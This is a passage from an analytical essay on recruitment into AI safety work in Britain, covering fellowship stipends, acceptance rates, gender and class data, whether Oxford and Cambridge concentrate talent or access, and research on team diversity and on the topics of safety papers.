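Some of the Oxbridge groups also opened to people from outside their universities. OAISI's *Apply to ARBOx2* invited them to a two-week technical bootcamp in Oxford, where they would build a small language model from scratch. AI safety groups have also spread to many more universities through networks such as Kairos's.

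Some institutions have moved to London. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) left Oxford for King's Cross in April 2025. BlueDot moved from Cambridge to London in 2023 and made San Francisco its headquarters in 2026. Several training programmes share a London office, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), with Apollo Research. One is ARENA, a five-week course in the programming and research skills needed for technical safety work. Participants in its summer 2026 course told ARENA that they learnt most about the wider field over shared lunches and dinners at LISA.

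A system centred on London is fairer than one in which people made useful contacts at dinners in Oxford colleges, because nobody needs three A grades to move to London, though they do need somewhere to live.

### Money

The London fellowships pay their participants. Nawab (2026) advertised a stipend of £11,000 for 13 weeks at LASR Labs, where teams of three or four write a research paper with a supervisor. A graduate who lives on £1,800 a month would spend about half of the stipend in that time. Pivotal, a nine-week research fellowship at LISA, paid between £6,000 and £8,000 in early 2026, plus meals and help with accommodation. MATS, which runs in London and Berkeley, offered $15,000 for 12 weeks in summer 2026, plus housing, meals and travel, and the newest call on CEA's forum, for January 2027, offers $6,400 a month.

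Longer funding also partly addresses the complaint that graduates run out of money between grants. About three-quarters of MATS fellows continue into a paid extension of six to twelve months. Pivotal extends strong projects by up to six months, and approved about 90 per cent of extension requests in one recent cohort. Extensions let fellows plan most of a year ahead, but they help only people who have already won a place.

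Smaller sums help people get started. ML4Good's British bootcamp in September 2026 had about 20 places. ML4Good asked participants to pay for their own travel but offered some help to those who needed it. BlueDot Impact's *We’ve given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes 77 awards averaging about $650, mostly for computing for small experiments. Most went to people who had taken or helped to teach BlueDot's courses. A student without a university laboratory could use a grant to run a first experiment and have something to show in later applications.

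Most of the paid programmes are full-time and in person, so they suit people who can leave a job or a family for three months. The part-time alternatives are much smaller. In 2025, 16 people completed GovAI's remote policy course, which runs for twelve weeks and is designed to fit around work or study. Members of EA have complained that the movement's career advice offers little to people who lack savings or a mentor, or who have relatives to look after.

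### Choosing among strangers

Paid places attract far more applicants than the programmes can take. The table uses figures from ARENA, MATS's analysis of its own selection process (2026) and GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Programme | Applications | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, January 2026 | about 370 | 34 | 9% |
| ARENA, May 2026 | 571 | 30 to 35 | 5–6% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | about 2,200 | about 120 | 5% |
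| GovAI fellowships, 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | under 0.5% |

ARENA gives two different figures for how many people it accepted in May. GovAI counts applications and may include some for its other programmes, so its fellowship applicants probably had slightly better odds than the table suggests, though the odds were still very poor. GovAI ran three fellowship cohorts that year, two in London and one in Washington.

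Opening a programme to everyone does not create more places. ARENA received about 280 applications for its autumn 2025 course and 571 two courses later, but the number of places stayed near 30, so an applicant's chance of an offer fell from about one in ten to one in nineteen. When so few applicants get in, how a programme selects them matters more than whether it invites everyone to apply.

ARENA sets a coding test and then interviews people. An able programmer who knows nobody in the field can pass a test, which is why reformers like them. MATS used to let each research team pick from its own applicants, and in summer 2026 it moved to a central review in which reviewers did not see some of the applicants' details. A language model screened out the weakest applications and graded the rest. About 600 people went forward to individual mentors, who ranked those they wanted. For experimental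 research, MATS calculated the score that decided who went forward like this:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS first multiplied the research mark by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the teams they had applied to, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. Suppose two people both earn 80 for research and 70 for everything else. The one who has already worked on AI safety scores 75, while the other, whose research was in particle physics, scores 59 if MATS treats it as distant. The adjustment is reasonable, because a mentor with 12 weeks wants someone who can start at once, but it also gives a large advantage to people who found the field early. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* mentions three other routes past the cut-off, so a low score did not always rule an applicant out.

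MATS found that scores on its standard coding test predicted who got in but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. The pattern held in three cohorts, and the analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. The finding is weaker than it looks because mentors rate only people who were admitted, most of whom did well on the test. If everyone in a group can program competently, small differences in their scores may not predict their ratings, but the test could still have kept out people who could not program.

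The same analysis recommends showing mentors which applicants have a reference from an AI safety organisation. Of the kinds of reference that MATS compared, these best predicted whether a mentor would want an applicant. They predicted performance only modestly, and most of that effect disappeared once the analysts accounted for other parts of the application. If MATS followed both recommendations, it would give more prominence to references that depend on knowing the right people, and less weight to something applicants can do without any contacts.

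Mentors understandably value such references, because senior researchers are scarce, each can supervise only a few people, and application forms are a weak guide. In the three cohorts that MATS tested, everything in the application explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings.

AISI is the largest British AI safety employer that has to recruit openly. By law, the civil service must generally appoint people on merit after fair and open competition, whereas a small charity can hire someone without advertising the job. Outsiders therefore have the right to compete for jobs at AISI, and some grounds for complaint if they are rejected after an unfair competition.

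A fair competition can still favour a familiar kind of candidate. The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises that its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and describes its team as close-knit. The London programmes also give their participants a head start with AISI. ARENA teaches Inspect, the institute's publicly available software for testing AI models, and an AISI researcher spoke on its summer course, so students also meet someone who uses the software at work.

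### Women and ethnic minorities

Blind review is supposed to remove prejudice, including small amounts that nobody notices. The 2017 list of remedies cited a simulation in which bias accounted for 1 per cent of the variation in evaluation scores, yet the disadvantaged group held only 35 per cent of the top jobs instead of half. Small biases could build up similarly as people move from course to fellowship to job.

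MATS is the best place to look for an effect, because it published results by gender from before and after it introduced partly blind review. In MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, the "pass rate" is the share of applicants whom at least one mentor judged good enough. For the first two cohorts, it is the nearest available equivalent. The percentages of women in this table are calculated from its counts and exclude applicants who gave no gender.

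| MATS cohort | Women among applicants | Women's pass rate | Men's pass rate | Women among those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24% | 11.1% | 8.2% | 30% |
| 8 | 27% | 5.3% | 7.0% | 21% |
| 9 | 29% | 10.2% | 9.3% | 31% |
| 10 (partly blind) | 31% | 7.0% | 8.3% | 28% |

Women did slightly better than men in two cohorts and slightly worse in the other two, including the partly blind one. All these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Reviewers may not have been discriminating much in the first place, or the blinding may have covered too little to matter, since mentors still made the final choices.

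More women now apply, but their share of those accepted has not clearly risen. Women were 6 of 27 participants in ARENA's autumn 2025 course, 10 of 29 in the next and 7 of 26 in the one after, numbers too small to show a trend. Across the three courses, 28 per cent of participants were women, close to the 26.3 per cent of EA Survey respondents who were women in 2024.

Some organisations have therefore sought out women. LASR Labs advertised on a mailing list for women in machine learning, and in 2025 GovAI piloted a mentoring scheme for women who wanted to enter AI governance. A mentor can make an introduction or tell a woman that a job is worth applying for, which a test cannot do. Mentoring is hard to evaluate because women who seek a mentor are already interested in the field, and GovAI's report records the pilot but includes no results.

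There is less evidence on ethnicity. MATS compared applicants by race, but many in its ninth cohort had not answered the question and several groups were too small to compare usefully. Most MATS fellows do their research in the United States, but about half come from other countries. ARENA's summer course included people from India and Argentina. International recruitment brings in people whom a British group would never have met, but it doesn't show whether a black teenager from Birmingham has a better chance than before.

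### Other disciplines

Grants to established researchers are another way in, and the biggest British scheme is AISI's Alignment Project. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, reports that the scheme made its first awards in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries. More than £27 million was available by then, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If the first round used all of it, the average award would be about £450,000. Recipients can also get computing power and advice from AISI's scientists, and a second round was due to open in the summer.

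A mathematician or psychologist can take the project's funding without changing career, joining a movement or moving to London. It therefore reaches people whom fellowships miss, especially those who already have laboratories and financial commitments. The project's advisers include a professor of psychology and neuroscience, but more of them are computer scientists.

The announcement gives the number of countries but not the universities, so it doesn't show how much of the British money went to Oxford, Cambridge and London. It advertises that Britain has four of the world's top ten universities. A scheme that chooses strong proposals from senior academics will probably send much of its money to such universities, because many senior academics work there. It could make AI safety much more varied in subject without making it any less concentrated by university.

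Fellowships have begun to draw on other fields too. ARENA's summer 2026 intake included people trained in epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. GovAI planned a track in its 2026 summer fellowship in Britain for people with experience in fields such as communications, fundraising and running events. Most of the earlier programmes had trained researchers, so this track could reach people whose skills were not in mathematics or policy writing.

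### Are they the same graduates?

Open programmes increasingly select people who have already taken part in other programmes. ML4Good looks for people who have taken a first step, such as a BlueDot or university course. ARENA says it is not a true entry-level programme. Of the 26 people who finished its summer 2026 course, eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships, and six had full-time posts in the field confirmed before the course began. ARENA may well have made these people better at their jobs, but they had already entered AI safety without it.

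These programmes also take highly qualified people. Twelve of the 26 (46 per cent) had a doctorate or were working on one, compared with 39 per cent of the group that Open Philanthropy surveyed in 2020. The January course had only seven such people out of 29, and more software engineers, so the mix can change a good deal in a few months.

The table in MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* mostly shows applicants becoming more formally qualified, though the text concludes the opposite. Between the sixth and ninth cohorts, the share with doctorates rose from 20 to 28 per cent, and the share whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree fell from 44 to 35 per cent. The doctoral share then dropped to 8 per cent in the tenth cohort, but a quarter of that cohort is missing from the table. People who had never been to college made up at most 2 per cent of applicants.

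A count of degrees cannot show whether Oxbridge's share has fallen, because a doctorate from Hull counts the same as one from Cambridge. ARENA, MATS and GovAI publish much more about participants' qualifications and previous jobs than about their universities or parents' occupations. The programmes already ask applicants where they studied, or could easily do so, and reporting the answers would take very little effort.

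An open application form may not be enough to change the class mix. Wyness and colleagues studied British university entry, where anyone with the right grades may apply. Among lower-achieving pupils, those from private schools ended up on courses ranked about 15 percentiles higher than state pupils with similar results, largely because of how they applied. In AI safety, too, a confident applicant may try for a fellowship that an equally able but less confident one assumes is for somebody else. MATS found that people who reapplied did better than first-time applicants, mostly by getting through the early stages, but spending another year trying takes some confidence or savings.

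Advertising can help widen entry, depending on where it appears. Harvard FAS Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow* promotes one of the London fellowships to Harvard students, who already had plenty of opportunities. Pivotal is open to everyone, and it is reasonable for Harvard's careers office to advertise it, but a college whose careers staff don't know about AI safety will not post the same notice.

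Some people in the field prefer to let many people in at the start and select hard later. An influential 2022 memo warned that recruiting a mass movement would dilute the quality of AI safety research. One founder of a training organisation later replied that the field could teach large numbers and still demand high standards for grants and advanced programmes. This is a sensible answer to the worry about quality, but it also means that the advanced programmes decide who gets to do the work. A free course can therefore teach 10,000 people about AI safety without doing much to help them get jobs in it.

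### EA without the name

Many of the new programmes present themselves as AI safety organisations and do not ask anyone to join EA. Students used to have to start with an EA reading group, but those who dislike the movement can now take BlueDot's course and apply to LASR Labs without hiding their dislike.

How people hear about these programmes has changed less. ARENA advertises in what it calls "relatively narrow channels", including the 80,000 Hours job board, established AI safety networks and its own mailing list, because it wants applicants who know something about the subject. MATS, LASR Labs, Pivotal and ML4Good have advertised on EA's main forum. GovAI still gets money from Coefficient Giving and other funders close to the movement.

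MATS also tests applicants' opinions. According to its *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, MATS asked applicants to rank AI risks and scored from 0 to 100 how closely their rankings matched a reference list. Cremer had complained that EA employers never defined the value alignment they were looking for, but MATS has defined a version of it. An applicant who considers unfair algorithms more urgent than uncontrollable ones would presumably lose marks if the list ranks them the other way round, however good her reasons.

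There is a decent argument for asking, since the skills these programmes teach are just as useful for building more powerful AI. ARENA's first criterion is whether a person is likely to work on safety instead. A charity that pays for someone's training can reasonably want to know what they will do with it, but it could find out by asking about their plans. Requiring applicants to match a ranking of risks is stricter, and could turn away somebody who intends to spend thirty years on AI safety but disagrees about the main danger.

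Agreeing about AI risk still commits a person to less than agreeing with EA does. A cryptographer can fear uncontrollable AI and have no interest in longtermism or expected value. Only one of the 29 participants in ARENA's January 2026 course was there as an EA organiser, though others may have belonged to the movement without working for it. The summer intake included more academics from outside AI safety, and its participants were less confident at the start that technical AI safety was the right career for them, averaging 7.4 out of 10 compared with 8.3 in January. By the end both groups averaged 8.7.

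## Did selection at Oxford and Cambridge find talent or access?

Critics and defenders agree that Oxford and Cambridge supplied far more than their share of recruits, but they disagree about why. Defenders think these universities concentrate talent, meaning people who would do good AI safety work if given the chance. Critics think the universities concentrate access, in the form of active groups, nearby researchers, introductions and spare time. The same money and effort spent in Leeds would find clearly fewer good recruits if the defenders are right, and about as many if the critics are right.

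Nobody seems to have tried this, so the evidence is indirect. Both explanations could be partly true, in which case the size of the difference in talent matters most.

### Recruits per undergraduate

One test is to divide the number of recruits from each university by its number of undergraduates. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of 217 people, 7 per cent had been undergraduates at MIT and 8 per cent at each of Oxford and Cambridge. But MIT had about 4,500 undergraduates in 2019, while Oxford and Cambridge had about 12,000 each. That is 3.4 respondents per 1,000 undergraduates for MIT and 1.4 for each of the other two. Yale's rate was close to MIT's, and Harvard's and Stanford's were close to Oxbridge's.

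Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard and Stanford had the student groups that respondents credited most, but oddly their rates per student were lower than those of MIT and Yale. The groups themselves presumably didn't put off enough people to explain the gap. MIT mostly teaches science and engineering, whereas Oxford's 12,000 students include many studying law or classics. An American funder probably knew more Americans. And someone who studied at MIT and first met effective altruists during a doctorate at Oxford would still count towards MIT's rate.

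Differences in outreach make such rates even harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in every 1,000 students at Cambridge and 5 in every 1,000 at Leeds would make good researchers. If a busy Cambridge group reaches 60 per cent of those students and a tiny Leeds group reaches 6 per cent, Cambridge produces 6 recruits per 1,000 students and Leeds 0.3. Cambridge's rate is twenty times higher, although its students are only twice as likely to be suitable. An analyst could recover the true ratio by dividing each rate by the share of students the group reached, but Open Philanthropy did not have those figures.

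Effective altruism's reach varied between universities. *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA yet* (Caviola, Morrisey and Lewis, 2022) reports a campus study that questioned about 100 students at each of several universities. In that study, 17 per cent of those questioned at Stanford knew of effective altruism, compared with 13 per cent at LSE and 3 per cent at Columbia. Columbia is nearly as hard to get into as Stanford, so the gap between them probably reflects how much work organisers had done.

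The results also depend on whom a survey includes. Oxford and Cambridge were much further ahead of other universities in the 2019 EA Survey than among the 217 people in Open Philanthropy's survey. Rose suspected that his selection of respondents or his focus on longtermists explained the difference, but he could not say how.

### More students or likelier ones?

Another argument against concentrating on elite universities is their size. Lemien (2022), in *Should EA shift away (a bit) from elite universities?*, calculated that groups at the eight Ivy League colleges could reach about 63,000 undergraduates, compared with about 287,000 at eight of the largest American universities in the national top 50. The Ivy League groups would therefore reach more suitable students only if their undergraduates were more than 4.6 times as likely to be suitable. Lemien had spent half an hour on the idea and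 proposed testing it by setting up groups at a couple of big universities and watching them for a couple of years.

Marcel D, who had organised a group at the University of Mississippi, replied that size had not helped much there. He put up flyers, spoke to classes totalling 150 to 200 students and provided free pizza. He also wrote an unrelated article for a student publication on condition that its editor came to a meeting. He still could not find a co-organiser or keep attendance up into a second term. He guessed that the proportion of suitable students is 5 to 20 times as high at prestigious universities as at middling ones. He also pointed out that a group at a university five times the size does not reach five times as many people.

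Marcel D's experience at Mississippi deserves some weight, but it was a poor test of Lemien's proposal. Mississippi is not in the top 50, Covid arrived the following term, and Marcel D was busy with his thesis and had not heard of the reading groups and retreats that organisers used elsewhere.

Manchester and Leeds together have roughly 60,000 undergraduates, and Oxford and Cambridge about 25,000. Groups at Manchester and Leeds would therefore have more suitable students to find, unless Oxbridge students were at least 2.4 times as likely to be suitable. Eight big universities, such as Manchester, Leeds, Birmingham, Nottingham, Edinburgh, Glasgow, Bristol and University College London, have about 200,000 undergraduates, which raises the threshold to eight times, but eight groups also cost more than two.

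A-level grades give a rough idea of whether Oxbridge could clear these thresholds. *Differences in degree outcomes* (2015), published by HEFCE, the council that then funded English universities, covers people who graduated in 2013–14. About 28,700 of them had at least three A grades. Oxford and Cambridge can have produced no more than about 8,000 graduates that year, so at least 70 per cent of these high achievers studied somewhere else. But they made up only about one in ten graduates of other universities, whereas nearly everyone at Oxbridge had such grades. Manchester and Leeds together would match Oxbridge's number of straight-A students if about 42 per cent of their students had three As. A few large British universities might manage that, but most would not.

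The answer also depends on how exceptional recruits need to be. A field that needs thousands of competent researchers has a much stronger reason to recruit widely than one looking for a dozen prodigies. American admissions scores suggest that about a quarter of students at the University of Maryland score well enough to be in the top three-quarters at Harvard. Maryland is much bigger, so it may well have more students at that level. But one effective altruist who knew about 40 people from national olympiad training camps or research contests said that nearly all had gone to top-ten universities. One person's acquaintances are a small and biased sample, and olympiad success depends on coaching as well as ability.

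### Elite degrees as a guide to ability

If elite universities select for talent, their graduates should do better when employers test them. A senior staff member at Rethink Priorities, who had screened perhaps 10,000 applicants for more than 50 jobs, said that in their experience a degree from somewhere like Harvard or Oxford did not predict who did well on tests, got hired or succeeded in the job.

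A colleague doubted the claim, because five of the twelve people working on longtermism at Rethink Priorities had been to elite universities and two more were borderline cases. If such degrees made no difference to hiring, about half of the applicants would also have needed to have one. The person who made the claim had not analysed any data, because Rethink Priorities did not collect it, but then counted 13 people from top-25 universities among 41 researchers and executives, and admitted that this might undercut the claim.

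In the 2019 EA Survey, 22 per cent of respondents had attended a top-20 university. If applicants to Rethink Priorities were similar and an elite degree made no difference, about 9 of the 41 staff would have come from such universities. The actual count was 13, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in ten. Taken at face value, the count implies that elite applicants were about 1.6 times as likely as others to be hired, far below Marcel D's guess of 5 to 20 times. The true figure could be lower, because the count used a longer list of universities than the survey and included postdoctoral posts. Rethink Priorities also works on much besides AI.

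British degree results are a test of the admissions process. If private schools coach pupils to better grades than their ability warrants, state pupils with the same grades should do better than them at university. HEFCE's *Differences in degree outcomes* (2014) followed about 130,000 people who started degrees in 2007 and found that state pupils did. Among pupils with the equivalent of eight B grades at GCSE, 52 per cent of those from state schools got a first or upper second, compared with 43 per cent of those from private schools. Among those with eight As, the gap was smaller, at 73 per cent against 69.

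HEFCE's later study printed the overall results the wrong way round. The University of Buckingham (2015) pointed out that private pupils were nine percentage points ahead once everyone was included, because they arrive with better grades. HEFCE admitted the mistake, according to The Independent's *State school students 'get better degrees' than private school pupils*, but the finding about pupils with equal grades stood. Cambridge Assessment, an exam organisation, found the same pattern, including at the Russell Group of leading research universities. It used a different year's graduates and a different method, according to Times Higher Education's *Cambridge study details state school students’ ‘advantage’ over private school peers*.

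The effect is modest. Of state pupils with three As, 38 per cent got a first, and HEFCE's model predicts that 32 per cent would have if they had gone to private school. Of state pupils with AAB, 29 per cent got a first. State pupils therefore did about as well as private pupils whose A-level results were two-thirds of one grade higher. A university that selects strictly on grades will miss some able state pupils, but not enough to make the average student at Leeds as strong academically as the average student at Cambridge.

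*Academic Performance of Undergraduate Students at Cambridge by School/College Background* (Parks, 2011) found no significant difference between school types in final exams from 2005 to 2010. A later analysis of exams from 2013 to 2019, *The evidence concerning justification of differential offers at the University of Cambridge*, compared students with matching A-levels. Disadvantaged groups did not consistently do better than their peers, and some did slightly worse, which the analysis attributes to continuing disadvantages such as family difficulties and paid work. It left out mathematics, an obvious source of alignment researchers, because Cambridge sets an extra entrance exam for it.

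These results slightly favour the defenders. If Cambridge had demanded much more of state applicants than of private ones with the same grades, the state pupils it admitted should have done better. But neither analysis could include people who never applied, or whose schools left them a grade or two short. According to Wonkhe's *Some private schools are more equal than others*, leavers from the wealthiest private day schools were about 15 times as likely as state pupils to reach Oxbridge. Some of those schools select very able children, but two-thirds of a grade is far too little to explain a gap that large.

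Oxford's exam results give the critics some support. Cherwell found that, over eight years, 29.9 per cent of privately educated students got firsts in their first-year exams, compared with 21.7 per cent of state-educated students. The gap roughly halved by finals, when the figures were 39.9 and 35.7 per cent. Better preparation at school could explain an early lead that fades. But the gap at finals has grown, reaching 11.5 percentage points in 2023–24, and Cherwell did not adjust for A-levels or subject.

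Graduates' later careers are a worse guide to talent. Smarick (2025) summarises research by the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues, who found that attending one of twelve elite American universities itself raises a student's chances of an elite job. When CEA used universities' records of influential graduates to choose its focus universities, it was therefore partly measuring the advantages those universities give.

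### Students nobody had reached

If the access explanation is right, there should be many suitable people whom nobody has approached. Caviola and colleagues looked for them at New York University, which is large and selective but less prestigious than the Ivy League. They gave 938 students a one-page introduction to effective altruism and measured their agreement with it, their interest in learning more, their concern for effectiveness and their willingness to help distant strangers. They found that 8.8 per cent scored at least 5 out of 7 on all four measures. Only about one in seven of these sympathetic students clearly knew already what effective altruism was.

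Scaled up to the university's 50,000 students, this suggests about 3,800 sympathisers who had never heard of the movement. Students with higher scores on the SAT, the American admissions test, were more likely to know of it but no more likely to agree with it, as the critics would predict. *How many people have heard of effective altruism* used similar questions and produced broadly similar estimates for this population.

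But while more than a quarter of the students said they would like a newsletter, only 2.3 per cent clicked the link and at most two people signed up. One reader guessed that 5 per cent of the sympathetic students would make a major change in their lives. That comes to about 220 people at New York University, where the researchers estimated that around 175 enrolled students had already joined the EA group or taken its course. AI safety was the least popular of the careers listed in the survey, and students with high SAT scores found the argument about AI risk slightly less convincing. The survey shows that many people had not heard the ideas, but gives little evidence of how many would have become good researchers.

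All but one of CEA's focus universities were in Britain or the United States, so its choice also left out most of the non-English-speaking world. One critic objected that attending a university on the list was harder for a French or German student than for a British one, because studying abroad is harder than studying at home. The same critic complained that world rankings favour English-speaking countries, but largely withdrew this after finding British and American universities just as dominant in a ranking that seemed less biased.

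The point about studying abroad still stands, and it matters in London because employers there recruit internationally. One effective altruist had the impression that Germany and Australia had many members of the movement for their populations, although Germany has a weak university hierarchy and Australia has few universities that are hard to enter. If that impression is right, a movement can find people without elite universities to gather them.

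### The first organiser and the fifth

A funder deciding where to spend its next £50,000 can ignore much of this dispute. Oxford may produce more recruits per organiser on average and still be the wrong place for another one, because the first organisers will already have found the easiest people to recruit. Suppose that Oxford has 40 suitable students and Leeds 15, and that each organiser recruits a quarter of those whom nobody has yet recruited. The number that organiser *n* adds is:

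suitable students × 0.25 × 0.75ⁿ⁻¹

| Organiser | Recruits added at Oxford | Recruits added at Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 3.8 |
| Second | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Third | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Fifth | 3.2 | 1.2 |

In this example, the first four organisers should all go to Oxford and the fifth to Leeds. Ten organisers would recruit about 38 people if they were all at Oxford, but about 50 if four were at Oxford and the other six were each at a different university like Leeds. Even if Oxford had twenty times as many suitable students as Leeds, the twelfth organiser would recruit more people at Leeds.

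In practice, a second organiser may add more than the first, because two can share the work and cover for each other. A lone organiser in a new place may fail, as happened in Mississippi. Oxford organisers could also draw on the researchers who worked nearby. These are good reasons to start at Oxford and staff its group properly, but they don't justify spending $3 million a year on one campus, as a CEA manager once expected to do, while most large British universities had no paid organiser.

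### An experiment

To find out whether Oxbridge concentrates talent or access, a funder would have to make the same recruiting effort at different universities. It could pick Oxford, Cambridge and ten big universities that are strong in computing and mathematics, and give each the same budget, the same syllabus and equally experienced organisers. At each university, the organisers would invite students from colleges or halls of residence chosen at random. People who would have found the field anyway should be equally common among invited and uninvited students, so the difference in recruits between the two would show how many the organisers had added. Some invited students would bring uninvited friends, which would blur the comparison a little.

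Five years later, assessors would mark samples of the recruits' work without knowing where anyone had studied, and the funder would compare the number of good additional recruits per pound. A clearly better result for Oxbridge would support those who defend recruiting there.

A poor result in Leeds would not prove that its students had less talent, because they may also have less free time. Oxford discourages undergraduates from working during term, and student journalists found that 20 per cent of its students had jobs, compared with 57 per cent nationally. The funder could check this by paying some participants at every university for their hours on the course. If payment closed most of the gap between universities, lack of money was the obstacle.

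The experiment could not reliably detect a small difference. If Oxford and Cambridge each gained ten recruits a year and two other universities gained five each, the totals after three years would be 60 and 30, a gap that chance would rarely produce. If the others gained eight each, the totals would be 60 and 48, which could easily be due to chance. Adding more universities would help only a little, because there is only one Oxford and one Cambridge. But a difference that small would hardly justify favouring them, and the experiment could detect an advantage close to the fivefold one that defenders of elite recruitment have suggested. Kairos already supports groups at nearly 100 universities, so much of the work would be equalising budgets, drawing lots and counting recruits.

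## Did a like-minded workforce do worse work?

Even if Oxford and Cambridge supplied unusually able recruits, the field could have suffered if those recruits thought too much alike. Critics say that similar people reason worse together, that they study too few things, and that they should not have so much say over public policy, however good their work is. Each complaint can be true without the others. Ten economists, for example, might reason well about inflation and never study care homes. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* separates reasons for diversity that concern knowledge from those that concern ethics, and argues that confusing different kinds of diversity leads to unjustified conclusions.

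### Can a mixed group beat the best individuals?

The critics' best-known mathematical argument comes from Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated searchers looking for the highest point on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random height between 0 and 100. Every searcher has a rule of three different numbers from 1 to 12. A searcher with the rule (1, 4, 11) looks one point ahead and moves there if it is higher, then tries four points ahead, then eleven, and stops when none of the three steps leads upwards. Members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, so the group stops only where every member is stuck.

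Hong and Page ranked all the possible searchers by how well they did alone, then compared a group of the best with a group picked at random. The table gives the average height each group reached over 50 trials.

| Group size and longest possible step | Best searchers | Random searchers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 members, 12 points | 92.6 | 94.5 |
| 20 members, 12 points | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| 10 members, 20 points | 93.5 | 96.1 |

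The random groups beat the groups of best searchers because the best searchers had similar rules and got stuck in the same places. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) and found one landscape where the numbers 4 and 12 appeared in all nine of the best rules. Random groups of nine won on 97.6 per cent of the 1,000 landscapes tested, though by only about two points on average.

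Hong and Page also proved a theorem. It assumes that no searcher always finds the best solution, that some searcher can improve on any other solution, and that one searcher is better on average than all the rest. If a recruiter draws searchers at random from the pool, then with probability one there are numbers N₁ and N, with N larger than N₁, for which:

performance of N₁ random searchers > performance of the best N₁ out of N random searchers

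The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that this shows very little. She imagined a pool of six searchers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six (the chance of missing any is below 1 in 1,000), and the theorem's assumptions guarantee that all six together find the best solution. Keeping the best fifty searchers from 10,000 throws will almost certainly give fifty copies of the single best one, who sometimes fails, and fifty copies do no better than one. The theorem therefore compares the whole pool with copies of one searcher, which is not a choice any employer faces.

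Thompson also thought the simulation showed the value of randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve their methods. When she built groups of ten whose rules differed as much as possible, they did worse than the median random group. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) also criticises the theorem, arguing that it uses unnecessary probability theory to state a simple fact. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) dismisses most of Thompson's objections but accepts that randomness matters, while *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) defends diversity as the cause. Grim and colleagues report that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones.

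Thompson seems right that the theorem has no bearing on hiring. The simulated result is real, but it depends heavily on the landscape. Hong and Page gave neighbouring points unrelated heights, so a rule that did well on one landscape was no more likely than any other to do well on the next. Grim and colleagues argue that Hong and Page's "best" searchers were the luckiest. When Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother, so that skill carried over between them, groups of experts typically beat more diverse groups. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that Hong and Page's models cannot reliably show when diversity beats ability.

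Much technical safety work probably resembles the smoother landscapes, because someone who is good at finding flaws in one AI model will often be good at finding them in the next. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which individual ability tended to matter more than diversity on hard technical problems, but less when people had to estimate a quantity. If that holds here, like-mindedness is a greater risk to the field's forecasts than to its code.

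Suppose, with invented dates, that very powerful AI will arrive in 2040. Three forecasters who think alike say 2030, 2032 and 2034. Three who think differently from one another say 2028, 2040 and 2055. Individually, the mixed group's forecasts are slightly worse, with an average error of nine years against eight. But their average is 2041, only one year out, while the like-minded group's is 2032, eight years out. The advantage disappears if the mixed group's errors all fall on the same side, as they would if its members had learnt about AI from the same reading list.

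Hong and Page were writing about differences in how people approach problems, not directly about class or schooling. They thought that race, sex, age and experience might well influence those approaches, but warned that socially mixed groups often have more conflict and more trouble communicating. At most, their result is a reason to hire a biologist, or someone who distrusts expected-value reasoning. It supports hiring from comprehensive schools only if people who went to them approach AI safety differently, and two mathematicians with the same training may approach it the same way even if they went to different kinds of school.

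### Evidence from real teams

The largest recent meta-analysis of diversity and team performance combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. It found that teams did slightly better when their members differed more in demographics (such as age, sex and ethnicity), in their jobs or in their ways of thinking. But every average correlation was below 0.1. At 0.1, a team of above-average diversity has about a 53 per cent chance of above-average performance, compared with 50 per cent if diversity and performance were unrelated.

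Earlier meta-analyses often found a small benefit from differences in expertise and none from demographic differences. In one, the correlation between demographic diversity and the quality of a team's work was −0.006, effectively zero. An older review gives critics of narrow recruitment some support, since it found that similar teams did better on easy tasks and mixed teams did better on difficult ones, and AI safety is surely difficult. Benefits and drawbacks may also cancel out in the averages, if mixed teams know more but argue more.

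Based on these studies, critics have little reason to expect that a more socially mixed team at a safety institute would do much better research. But diversity did no harm on average, so employers cannot cite performance as a reason to keep teams alike. Comparing teams within a field also cannot reveal a mistake that the whole field shares, the kind Cremer feared. If every team in AI safety assumed that nobody could stop AI development, the more diverse teams would not necessarily do better research than the others.

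### What safety researchers study

The complaint about narrow subject matter has better evidence. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examined 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, using Silva and Oduro's definitions. A more detailed second reading left 2,182 papers on AI safety and 4,226 on AI ethics. Safety papers grew from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers.

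| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| use automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| use studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| draw on systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

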